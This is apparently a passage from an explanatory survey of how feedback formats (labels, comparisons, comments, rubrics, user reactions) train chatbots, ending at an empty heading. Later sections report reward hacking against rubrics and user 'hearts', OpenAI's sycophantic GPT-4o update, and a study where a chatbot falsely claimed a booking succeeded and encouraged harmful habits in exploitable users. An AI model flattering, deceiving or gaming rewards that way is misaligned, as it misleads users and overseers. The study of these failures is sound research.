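Each format provides information the other lacks, so many projects collect both. *HelpSteer2-Preference* added comparisons to a dataset that already had ratings. A reward model trained on both the ratings and the comparisons scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test, which put it ahead of more than 140 other models in October 2024.

Collecting judgements in a good order can save money. A hundred answers form 4,950 possible pairs, and comparing the two worst doesn't help a team find the best. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) designed a method that can start with thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels to estimate roughly which items are good, then moves towards comparisons between the leading candidates as the estimates improve. It beat the few existing alternatives in simulations, which don't show how well it works with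 real annotators.

Goldberger and Rudi had to stop their method from overvaluing labels. Labels show the average quality of the collection, which makes the estimate for every item more certain but doesn't help to choose the best few. Someone checking a chatbot for harm often wants to know the average level, so the right mixture of formats depends on the purpose.

*A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (2024), on testing systems that write answers to search queries, suggests a similar order for a different reason. If an answer is compared only with another system's output, the test may set "one bad response against another". The paper proposes using yes-or-no or graded labels until an adequate answer turns up, and then comparing new answers with that one.

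The revised method in *HRLAIF* also begins with labels. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT first checked each answer against the known solution and labelled it right or wrong. The researchers then ranked every right answer above every wrong one, left the wrong answers tied, and had ChatGPT compare the reasoning only among the right ones. In spot checks by people, the accuracy of the comparisons rose from 56% with the basic method to 80% for mathematics, and from 48% to 82% for multiple-choice questions. The basic method did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions because ChatGPT tended to prefer detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were right.

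For research on harm, it can make more sense to rank the bad answers. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, gave 984 provocative prompts to three small language models and had pairs of students judge the answers. The students gave a 0 to any answer that wasn't harmful and ranked the harmful ones from 1 (least harmful) up to 3, without ties. The labels showed that the models gave harmful answers 58%, 61% and 49% of the time, and the ranks showed which of several harmful answers was worst.

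The researchers acknowledge a problem with putting both judgements into one number. If only one of the three answers is harmful, it gets a 1, although it is the worst. Instructions for robbing someone would get a 1 if the other two models refused and a 3 if they gave vaguer instructions. Each model's average score in the paper (1.01, 1.01 and 0.80) therefore depends partly on how badly the other models behaved. Recording the label and the rank in separate columns would avoid this. Allowing ties would also help, because the instructions forced students to rank equally harmful answers one above another.

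A team can also rank first and label afterwards. If annotators have already ranked 15 answers by harm, and the guidelines set a consistent threshold, they need only four labels to find where harmful answers begin. They label the middle answer first. If it is safe, so is every less harmful answer, and they next label the middle of the remaining half. This saves work only if the team needed the ranking anyway, because ranking 15 answers takes at least 41 comparisons in the worst case, while labelling all of them takes 15 judgements.

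## What do written comments and corrections add?

A user asks a chatbot for a joke to tell at an uncle's funeral, and it suggests, "Uncle Frank was so fat that the pallbearers had to make two trips." An annotator labels the answer harmful. The annotator may object to the topic because they think nobody should joke about death at a funeral, or to the target because the joke mocks a man whose widow is listening. Or they may dislike only the word "fat".

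Each fault needs a different correction. If the topic is wrong, the chatbot should have offered a fond memory instead. If the target is wrong, it could have teased the pallbearers, and if the wording is wrong, it could have said "big". A classifier trained only on the label might learn any of these lessons, or might learn to flag every joke about funerals. The comment "A joke is fine, but not about his weight" removes the ambiguity. Labels could remove it too if someone wrote several versions of the joke, each with one change, and annotators labelled them all, but writing one sentence is much quicker.

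### Turning a comment into training data

A label can go straight into a training formula as a 1 or a 0. No number stands for "not about his weight", so developers have to convert the comment first. They can do this in several ways:

- A language model rewrites the answer to follow the comment, and the developers train the chatbot on the new version, such as "Uncle Frank was late for everything, and today he got here before any of us."
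- The chatbot learns to predict the comment itself, as if it were the next message in the conversation. The hope is that a model that can predict complaints will also write better answers.
- A program turns the comment into a score, for example by classifying it as praise or criticism. This is cheap but throws away the reason.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes reward models that write a critique before they give a score. The critique may improve the score, but in ordinary reinforcement learning the chatbot receives only the score.

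### Labels, comments and corrections on the same conversations

The most direct test of comments against labels is in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers asked chatbots for help with everyday tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway. The chatbots could search the internet before replying. The worker labelled each reply good or bad. If it was bad, they wrote a comment on what was wrong and chose whether the fault lay in the search query, the use of the search results or somewhere else. They then corrected that step by supplying a better query, selecting a relevant passage from the results or writing a better reply. The conversation continued from the correction, so a bad reply didn't spoil the rest of it.

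The dataset contains more than 210,000 utterances in over 14,000 dialogues. The researchers trained two chatbots with about 3 billion parameters each, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different kinds of feedback from the first round. They used the labels in three ways. In reranking, the chatbot writes several replies and a classifier picks the best. In reward-based learning, the chatbot trains on the replies the classifier picked. The third method, DIRECTOR, puts the classifier inside the chatbot.

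### A classifier inside the chatbot

The last layer of a language model, called its head, gives every possible next word a probability. In the design that Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, introduced, a second head estimates how likely the text is to count as good if it continues with that word. The system then multiplies the two:

new probability = P(word) × P(good | word)^γ / Z

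Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and γ sets the influence of the classifier head. If γ is 0, the chatbot ignores it. Suppose that γ is 1, the chatbot has written "Uncle Frank was so", and only three words can come next:

| Next word | Language head | Classifier head | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fat | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% |
| big | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 51% |
| kind | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 38% |

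When annotators label only whole replies, training gives every word in a reply the same label. "Uncle" and "Frank" are therefore labelled bad in a bad reply, and the classifier head needs many examples to learn which words make a reply bad.

Reranking can't help if all the candidate replies are bad, whereas DIRECTOR can steer the chatbot away from a bad reply as it writes. Arora and colleagues tested this with toxic comments from Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia dataset. A separate classifier judged 60.7% of the original chatbot's replies safe, compared with 74.6% after reranking and 90.3% with DIRECTOR. People who checked 150 pairs of replies found 54 of the original chatbot's replies safe and 107 of DIRECTOR's. DIRECTOR's second head shares most of its computation with the first, so it added less than a tenth of a second per reply.

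### What the comparison found

Xu and colleagues had people talk to the trained chatbots and label each reply. The table shows the share of good replies.

| Feedback used for training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Labels, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Labels, with reward-based learning | 36.4% | – |
| Labels, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
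| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Fault-specific corrections | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Fault-specific corrections and labels, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Every kind of feedback helped. Corrected replies helped BlenderBot 2 more than labels did, but SeeKeR did 3.3 points better with labels than with corrected replies, and 4.2 points better than with comments.

These figures don't show that a label contains more useful information than a comment, because the training method changed along with the feedback. For BlenderBot 2, labels did slightly worse than comments when used for reranking and slightly better when used with DIRECTOR. Xu and colleagues tried only one method for comments. They trained the chatbot to predict them, with a marker to distinguish them from ordinary replies. This teaches the chatbot to avoid complaints only indirectly, and the researchers accept that another method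 might get more out of the comments. The amount of feedback also differed, since all 38,523 chatbot replies in the first round's training data had a label but only 6,601 had a rewritten version.

The measure of success may also have favoured labels, since DIRECTOR was trained on the same good-or-bad judgement that people later used to evaluate it. When the workers rated each conversation out of 5 at the end, DIRECTOR with labels alone scored no better than the original chatbots (3.07 against 3.09 for BlenderBot 2, and 3.48 against 3.52 for SeeKeR), while comments raised the ratings slightly, to 3.22 and 3.55.

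Fault-specific corrections beat corrected replies by 4.5 points for SeeKeR but only 1.7 for BlenderBot 2. When a chatbot has searched for the wrong thing, rewriting its final reply does little to teach it to write a better query. The gain may be larger for SeeKeR because it has separate steps for finding relevant information and writing the reply, so the researchers could train each step on its own corrections. Adding labels improved both chatbots further, probably because "bad" labels show a chatbot what to avoid as well as what to do instead, which it learns from the corrections.

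Corrections collected from one model can be used to train later ones. BlenderBot 3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on fault-specific corrections collected from the small chatbots and gave good replies 64.8% of the time. The figure was 43.0% for OPT-175B, a model of the same size that was given only a few examples in its prompt. BlenderBot 3 was also trained on other conversations, so the difference can't be attributed to the corrections alone.

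### What a comment costs

Rewriting is a more direct use of comments, and Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. Their method works as follows:

1. A version of GPT-3 summarises a post, and an annotator comments on the summary's most important shortcoming.
2. The model writes five revised summaries, using the post, the first summary and the comment.
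3. The model answers a yes-or-no question about whether each revision incorporates the comment. The system keeps the revision with the highest probability of "yes".
4. The researchers train GPT-3 on the revisions they kept.

The annotators also compared pairs of summaries and wrote ideal summaries. On average, a comparison took 62 seconds, a comment 183 seconds and an ideal summary 196 seconds. Writing a comment therefore took about three times as long as making a comparison, and almost as long as writing an ideal summary.

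After training on 5,000 examples of each kind, the researchers had people judge the models' summaries against human-written ones:

| Model | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 version that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the uncorrected summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions that used comments | 31.3% |
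| The same, choosing the best of 64 summaries with a reward model trained on comparisons | 50.8% |

The standard errors are nearly two points, so the lead of revisions over human-written summaries could be due to chance. Comparisons were more useful than comments when each was used alone. Using the comparison-based reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model worked better than training on revisions, although generating 64 summaries for every post takes a lot of computation. Combining the two methods worked best, which suggests that the two kinds of feedback provided different information. The 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation with different rival summaries, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

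Scheurer and colleagues also checked how much of the revisions' improvement came from the comments. When the model revised its summaries without seeing any comment, people preferred the revision 59.4% of the time. With the comment, this rose to 63.9%, so most of the benefit of a single revision came from giving the model a second try. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the figure to 69.1%. Even these chosen revisions addressed the comment's main point only 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions made without a comment.

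Current models follow instructions far better, so they would probably apply more of the comments they get. But they are also better at finding their own mistakes, so an ordinary comment would add less. Comments should be most valuable when they contain something the model couldn't have worked out, such as that Frank was sensitive about his weight.

### Labelling the part that is wrong

Annotators can also label parts of an answer, which shows where a fault is without requiring a written explanation. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to use one label for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages and another for false or unverifiable ones. A third label, for missing information, applied to the whole answer. The researchers trained one reward model for each type of fault. The first two models give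 each part of an answer +1 if it seems free of the fault and −1 otherwise. The scores are then multiplied by 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The chatbot wrongly replies that it takes longer, then correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and -0.5 for inaccuracy, while the second gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for accuracy. A reward model trained on comparisons would give the whole answer a single score, which wouldn't show which sentence was wrong.

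An experiment on toxicity shows most clearly the value of feedback that locates problems within a text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using Perspective API to score either the whole text once or the text so far after every sentence. In the second case, each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity score. The most toxic of four outputs per prompt had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one score per text and 0.081 after training with one score per sentence. Both kinds of score came from the same classifier, so better judgement of toxicity can't explain the difference.

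The results were less decisive with human feedback on factual answers. In 200 cases, people preferred the model trained on passage labels 30.5% of the time and the model trained on comparisons 24.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. Chance could easily explain that gap. The passage-label model led clearly on completeness, winning 19.5% of cases and losing 9.5%.

Narrow questions also seem easier to learn from. A reward model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, whereas one trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Separate reward models also let a team change its priorities without collecting new feedback. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became less complete and about a quarter shorter. With overall comparisons, annotators have already made that trade-off.

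Marking the faults in one answer and comparing four answers each took annotators about six minutes. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, also found that detailed feedback took little extra time. Their annotators read two long answers based on a source document, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds, compared with 419 for the choice alone. Comments probably added relatively more time for Scheurer and colleagues because their summaries were only a sentence or two long. People can compare short summaries quickly, but with long answers they spend most of their time reading carefully, whichever kind of feedback they give.

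CH-Wang and colleagues then had the chatbot, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, rewrite one disliked passage at a time. Each rewrite produced a pair of texts, before and after the change, so 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 pairs. The model trained on these pairs had an Elo score (a rating based on wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on the annotators' ordinary comparisons. By the usual Elo formula, the first model should win about 73% of contests with the second.

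The human evaluation covered only 40 prompts, and its confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. A larger automatic evaluation found a similar advantage. Training on only the first and final versions of each answer gave a score of 1612, so most of the gain didn't depend on breaking the revision into steps. DPO sometimes failed badly on the step-by-step pairs, so the researchers used a different training loss. These failures fit DPO's known weakness with nearly identical answers.

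### Does a comment add anything to a choice?

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reaches a less favourable conclusion about comments from the HelpSteer3 dataset. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to measure how well each annotator's feedback predicts the majority's choice between two answers. The annotator's own choice provided most of the information. Adding the strength of their preference, and then their comment, provided little more.

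The test strongly favours choices, because each annotator's vote helps to decide the majority. If three annotators choose at random between two options, each vote still matches the majority 75% of the time. It therefore provides about 0.19 bits of information about the majority verdict, even though that verdict is meaningless.

The way the dataset was built makes the problem worse. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five judgements of each pair and kept the three that agreed most. If five people chose between two responses at random, at least three would always pick the same one, so keeping three who agreed would always produce a unanimous verdict. The actual filter also considered the strength of each preference, but it still made the votes look more predictive of the outcome. They also removed pairs on which the three remaining annotators still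 disagreed strongly, or for which any annotator had answered that neither response was valid, although comments might have been most informative in those cases.

Annotators gave the direction and strength of their preference on a single six-point scale, then justified it in a sentence or two. Once the choice is known, the justification can add little about which answer the annotator preferred. For the funeral joke, the comment "not about his weight" would get almost no credit in this test, even though it is exactly the information the chatbot needs.

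According to the survey, the value of feedback depends on the goal, and finding a faulty step in an argument requires more detailed feedback than a choice. Comments provided 0.89 bits of information about the strength of a preference, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three levels of strength. That figure may overstate what comments add, since an annotator who chooses "slightly better" may well repeat those words in the comment. A fairer test would measure whether comments help a model write answers that new readers prefer. Scheurer and colleagues came close to this when they compared revisions with and without comments, and found a modest benefit.

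### Turning reasons into yes-or-no questions

Recent training methods often list the reasons for a judgment before anyone judges an answer. Such a list is called a rubric, a term borrowed from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines an "atomic" rubric as one in which every criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer. Applying an atomic rubric therefore produces a set of binary labels, each with its reason attached.

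Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. One version of their method calculates the reward as

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

A rubric for the funeral joke, with the paper's weights, might look like this:

| Criterion | Importance | Weight | Met? |
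|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's widow could hear it without being hurt | Essential | 1.0 | no |
| It is affectionate | Important | 0.7 | no |
| It is one sentence long | Optional | 0.3 | yes |
| It avoids swearing | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes |

The pallbearer joke scores 1.2 / 2.9, or 0.41. The separate labels show what is wrong with it, but in the sum, points for brevity and clean language offset those lost for cruelty. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when they showed a language model the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. The list of reasons evidently helped, but adding up the labels with fixed weights wasn't the best way to use it.

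On HealthBench, a test based on medical conversations, a model trained on a judge's ratings scored 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, 31.7% when it saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on the reference answer. HealthBench itself uses rubrics written by doctors, so it suits models trained with rubrics. Rubrics also helped on a multiple-choice science test, but the relative gain was at most 7%.

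*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to ordinary requests. A language model finds useful questions by examining several answers of varying quality and listing the ways an answer could fail. Training on 130,000 of these checklists was the only method in the study that improved a small chatbot on all five benchmarks, though one of the conventional reward models did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. The grading wasn't purely binary, because the judge scored each yes-or-no question from 0 to 100.

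A program can check some criteria without a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates these, such as whether an answer gives the right time, from criteria that require an understanding of language.

A rubric can reward only what its writer thought of. In the checklist study, early versions of the chatbot sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to address the request directly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem even with an accurate judge. After training, strong judges using the rubric preferred the new model, but strong judges without it preferred the original. The new model's answers covered more of the required points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. With a weaker judge, the model also increasingly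 got credit for criteria it hadn't met, such as when it gave only one of two required facts.

Written comments can supply criteria that a rubric has missed. CH-Wang and colleagues used them to design their tick-boxes. Three annotators wrote free comments on passages in 100 answers, and the researchers sorted the comments into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Later annotators ticked the reasons that applied, and could still write a comment when none fitted.

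## Can users' reactions stand in for annotators' labels?

Labels, comments and rubrics take time to produce, but the company behind a popular chatbot gets millions of judgements from its users almost for free. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, add a heart to an answer, or complain in their next message. Developers can train on these reactions as binary labels, but users react under very different conditions from annotators.

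### What a button records

Annotators follow guidelines and label every item on a list, whereas a user sees one answer to their own question, has no guidelines, and decides whether to react at all. A thumbs-down could mean that the answer was wrong, too long, a refusal or bad news. Users know better than any annotator what they wanted, but they may have asked because they didn't know the answer, so they often can't tell whether the response is true.

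The person who reacts also isn't always the one at risk. Someone kept awake by a barking dog might be delighted with advice about giving it sleeping tablets, but the dog's owner has no way to rate that advice.

For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, looking mainly for people who had given feedback. About 76% had used the thumbs buttons, and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs buttons. The 78 people who had given no feedback through the website most often said they didn't know they could. OpenAI had asked users to report harmful outputs, but people who had written comments chose social or ethical concerns least often from the survey's list of reasons. The sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users in general, but a shortage of complaints about harm is still poor evidence that harm is rare.

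### Why silence isn't a negative label

Most answers get no reaction, and it is tempting to count them all as failures. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, show what is wrong with this by writing a positive reaction as a product:

reaction = preference × action

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer, and action is 1 if the user is inclined to show it, for example by copying the answer or adding a heart. The reaction is 1 only if both preference and action are 1. A reaction of 0 can therefore mean that the user disliked the answer, or liked it but did nothing.

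Selection bias arises because users are more likely to react to some answers than to others. Suppose 80% of users like an explanation of a tax form, and one in 1,000 of them adds a heart. Only 60% like a birthday poem, but one in 50 of them adds a heart. If 10,000 people see each, the explanation gets 8 hearts and the poem gets 120. A classifier trained on hearts would score the poem far higher, although more people liked the explanation.

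Wang and colleagues address this by estimating preference and action separately. For each answer without a reaction, their method estimates the probability that the user liked it and trains the reward model on that probability instead of a 0. In a test on PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model's scores explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% when silence counted as a negative label. On two datasets about answer quality, their method raised the figure from 12% to 31% and from 15% to 52%.

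The reactions in these tests were simulated. The researchers took datasets with known labels and hid some of the positive ones, so they could check the results against the originals. A company with real logs can't make that check. If 1% of users react to an answer, perhaps half liked it and one in 50 of those acted, or perhaps one in 50 liked it and half of those acted. The reactions alone fit both explanations equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the method's estimated probabilities are correct.

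### Hearts at Meta

Meta tested reactions as a training signal on its own chatbot, Meta AI, where users can press and hold an answer to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of messages get one. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to users returning. Hearting a ten-percentage-point larger share of answers on the first day went with 8% higher odds that a new user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already enjoy a chatbot might both add more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that extra hearts would bring anyone back.

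The training had three steps:

1. The team sampled one million answers from real conversations, choosing them so that 10% had a heart.
2. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict, from the answer and up to ten turns of conversation, whether the user had added a heart. They used cross-entropy, with 1 for a heart and 0 for none.
3. They trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with this model's score as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

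Step 2 counts silence as a negative label. This is reasonable for predicting hearts, but the predictions don't measure how many users were satisfied.

The model predicted hearts well. When it scored one answer with a heart and one without, it gave the first a higher score 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. However, none of the ten had been trained to attract hearts, so the result doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

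### Correcting for the sampling

Hearts were 100 times as common in the training data as in real use, which inflates the model's scores in the same way as class weighting. The correction is easiest with odds, the probability of a heart divided by the probability of no heart. Sampling multiplied them by

(0.1 / 0.9) / (0.001 / 0.999) = 111.

Converting the score to odds, dividing by 111 and converting back gives the true chance. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, so the true odds are 1/111 and the true chance is 1/112, or about 0.9%.

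| Raw score | True chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |

This assumes that the team sampled at random among answers with hearts and among those without, and that the scores were accurate probabilities for the resampled data.

The correction doesn't matter for picking the best of several answers, but it does for comparing averages. Raising one answer's raw score from 0.1 to 0.5 adds as much to the average as raising another's from 0.5 to 0.9, but the first change adds 0.8 hearts per 100 views and the second adds 6.6. A new chatbot could therefore have a higher average raw score than the old one and still get fewer hearts.

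### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the three versions of the chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
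| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.7% to 19% for the smaller increase and from 19% to 37% for the larger. They treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send dozens, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because scores learned from comparisons have no zero point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the more helpful answer about 56% of the time, a modest loss for an average answer.

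The heart model also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely add a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team kept them and relied on the safety reward to compensate. Safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

The strangest effect was that the chatbots trained on hearts learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original chatbot, and with the heart reward at 0.3, the chatbot sometimes answered gibberish with one goodbye after another. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Users often add one to the last message of a conversation they enjoyed, but saying goodbye sooner doesn't make a conversation more enjoyable.

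Otherwise, the training mainly made the chatbot more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The researchers found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and judged it useful mainly for tone. Training on reactions can therefore change a chatbot's personality in ways users reward, but the experiment gave no evidence that its answers became more accurate or safer.

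### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

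According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of each change on its own, so it is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

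OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and released it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

Users' approval influenced this model twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence that the training had worked. A fault that users enjoy can pass both stages. Annotators could have caught the flattery, but only if someone had anticipated it and given them a written rule against it.

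### When users approve of harm

Some users want harmful answers and praise the chatbot for them. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and used praise as encouragement. Labelling these answers "desirable" because users praised them would train the next chatbot to comply with such requests.

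This seems to depend on who is chatting. LMSYS comes from a website where people test chatbots, while WildChat is closer to everyday use. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better written and more demanding than average, so many users were probably pleased with a good answer to a hard question.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, with KTO, using praise and complaints as desirable and undesirable labels. On a benchmark of demanding real requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on feedback from LMSYS and to 24.3 after training on feedback from WildChat. Mistral's scores stayed about the same or improved. Poor detection of feedback may partly explain these results. In conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages their program flagged as feedback were correctly flagged, and it missed almost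 two thirds of the feedback.

Other users don't realise that an answer has harmed them, so they can't complain about it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier to examine over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, and in those where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory. But it was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

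The ratings cover whole conversations and come from users who chose to rate, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a more cautious reply. The study therefore can't prove that users approved because of the risky content. But since they approved of conversations that contained it, a thumbs-up is a poor test for this kind of harm.

An earlier experiment shows how training could make such harm worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small chatbot with KTO on thumbs-style feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot learned to say it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed out of the user's sight. In another, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise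 them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

These simulated users were easy to exploit because the researchers gave them descriptions that hinted at gullibility. Real people may give fewer clues. But a company watching its overall approval rate would have little chance of noticing the exploitation, since 2% of users can't change the rate by more than two percentage points.

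### The case for listening to users

Han and colleagues argue that a chatbot should satisfy the people who use it, and that annotators following a company's guidelines may want different things from those users. Users also ask about far more subjects than any annotation project covers. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false statements, together with comparisons from annotators, to make GPT-4 less likely to invent facts.

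The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a reward model entirely on users' follow-up messages. A language model sorted messages from WildChat into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded most of the unclear messages instead of counting them as negative, which left 186,000 examples. On standard tests, their 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with reward models trained on comparisons, some of them much larger. It scored 69.7% on a test of whether a reward model prefers correct answers to stylish ones, while the best of the others scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, its score of 86.0% was among the lowest of the models compared.

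The number of users mattered as well as the amount of data. With the same number of examples, models trained on feedback from ten times as many people did better. This gives user feedback an advantage over labels from a small team of annotators.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply directly to Liu and colleagues. They planted errors in good answers and asked language models to revise the answers, with or without a simulated user complaint. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. In tests using real complaints from chat logs, the large model resolved 89% of the problems when given the complaint and 70% when not. These last figures are much less certain, because a language model judged whether each problem was resolved,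 and its agreement with a human check had a kappa of only 0.24. The results also support using written complaints more than they support using buttons.

A user's complaint may be fair but not apply to anyone else. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the first recipe wasn't a bad answer to the original question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such cases, and it kept 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to anyone who might ask the same question.

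Researchers also have to decide what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues, who included rephrased requests and requests for more detail, found it in 30 of the 34 second messages they read in WildChat. Peng and colleagues, using a model, found clear feedback in only about 18% of a much larger sample from the same collection. The two studies used different definitions of feedback as well as different samples, so using reactions still requires labelling guidelines.

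Peng and colleagues' work on refusals shows how much can depend on those guidelines. They found about 572 complaints, 0.3% of the data, in which users objected to a proper refusal, and corrected the labels. When they trained their smaller model without the correction, the share of dangerous requests on which it preferred a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. On harmless requests, its preference for a helpful answer rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, so it had learned to favour answering most requests, including dangerous ones. To find the complaints, the team needed a standard for when a chatbot should refuse, which the complaining users couldn't have given them.

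## Can language models do the labelling?

A developer with a written standard for refusals or harm can give it to a language model instead of a person. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled the topic, relevance and stance of texts more accurately than crowdworkers, at about a thirtieth of the cost (cited in Wang and colleagues' study of posts about the 2024 US election). Models have improved a great deal since then, and labelling with them has become routine. Their labels are still hard to verify because the people who check them often disagree.

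### Giving a model the guidelines

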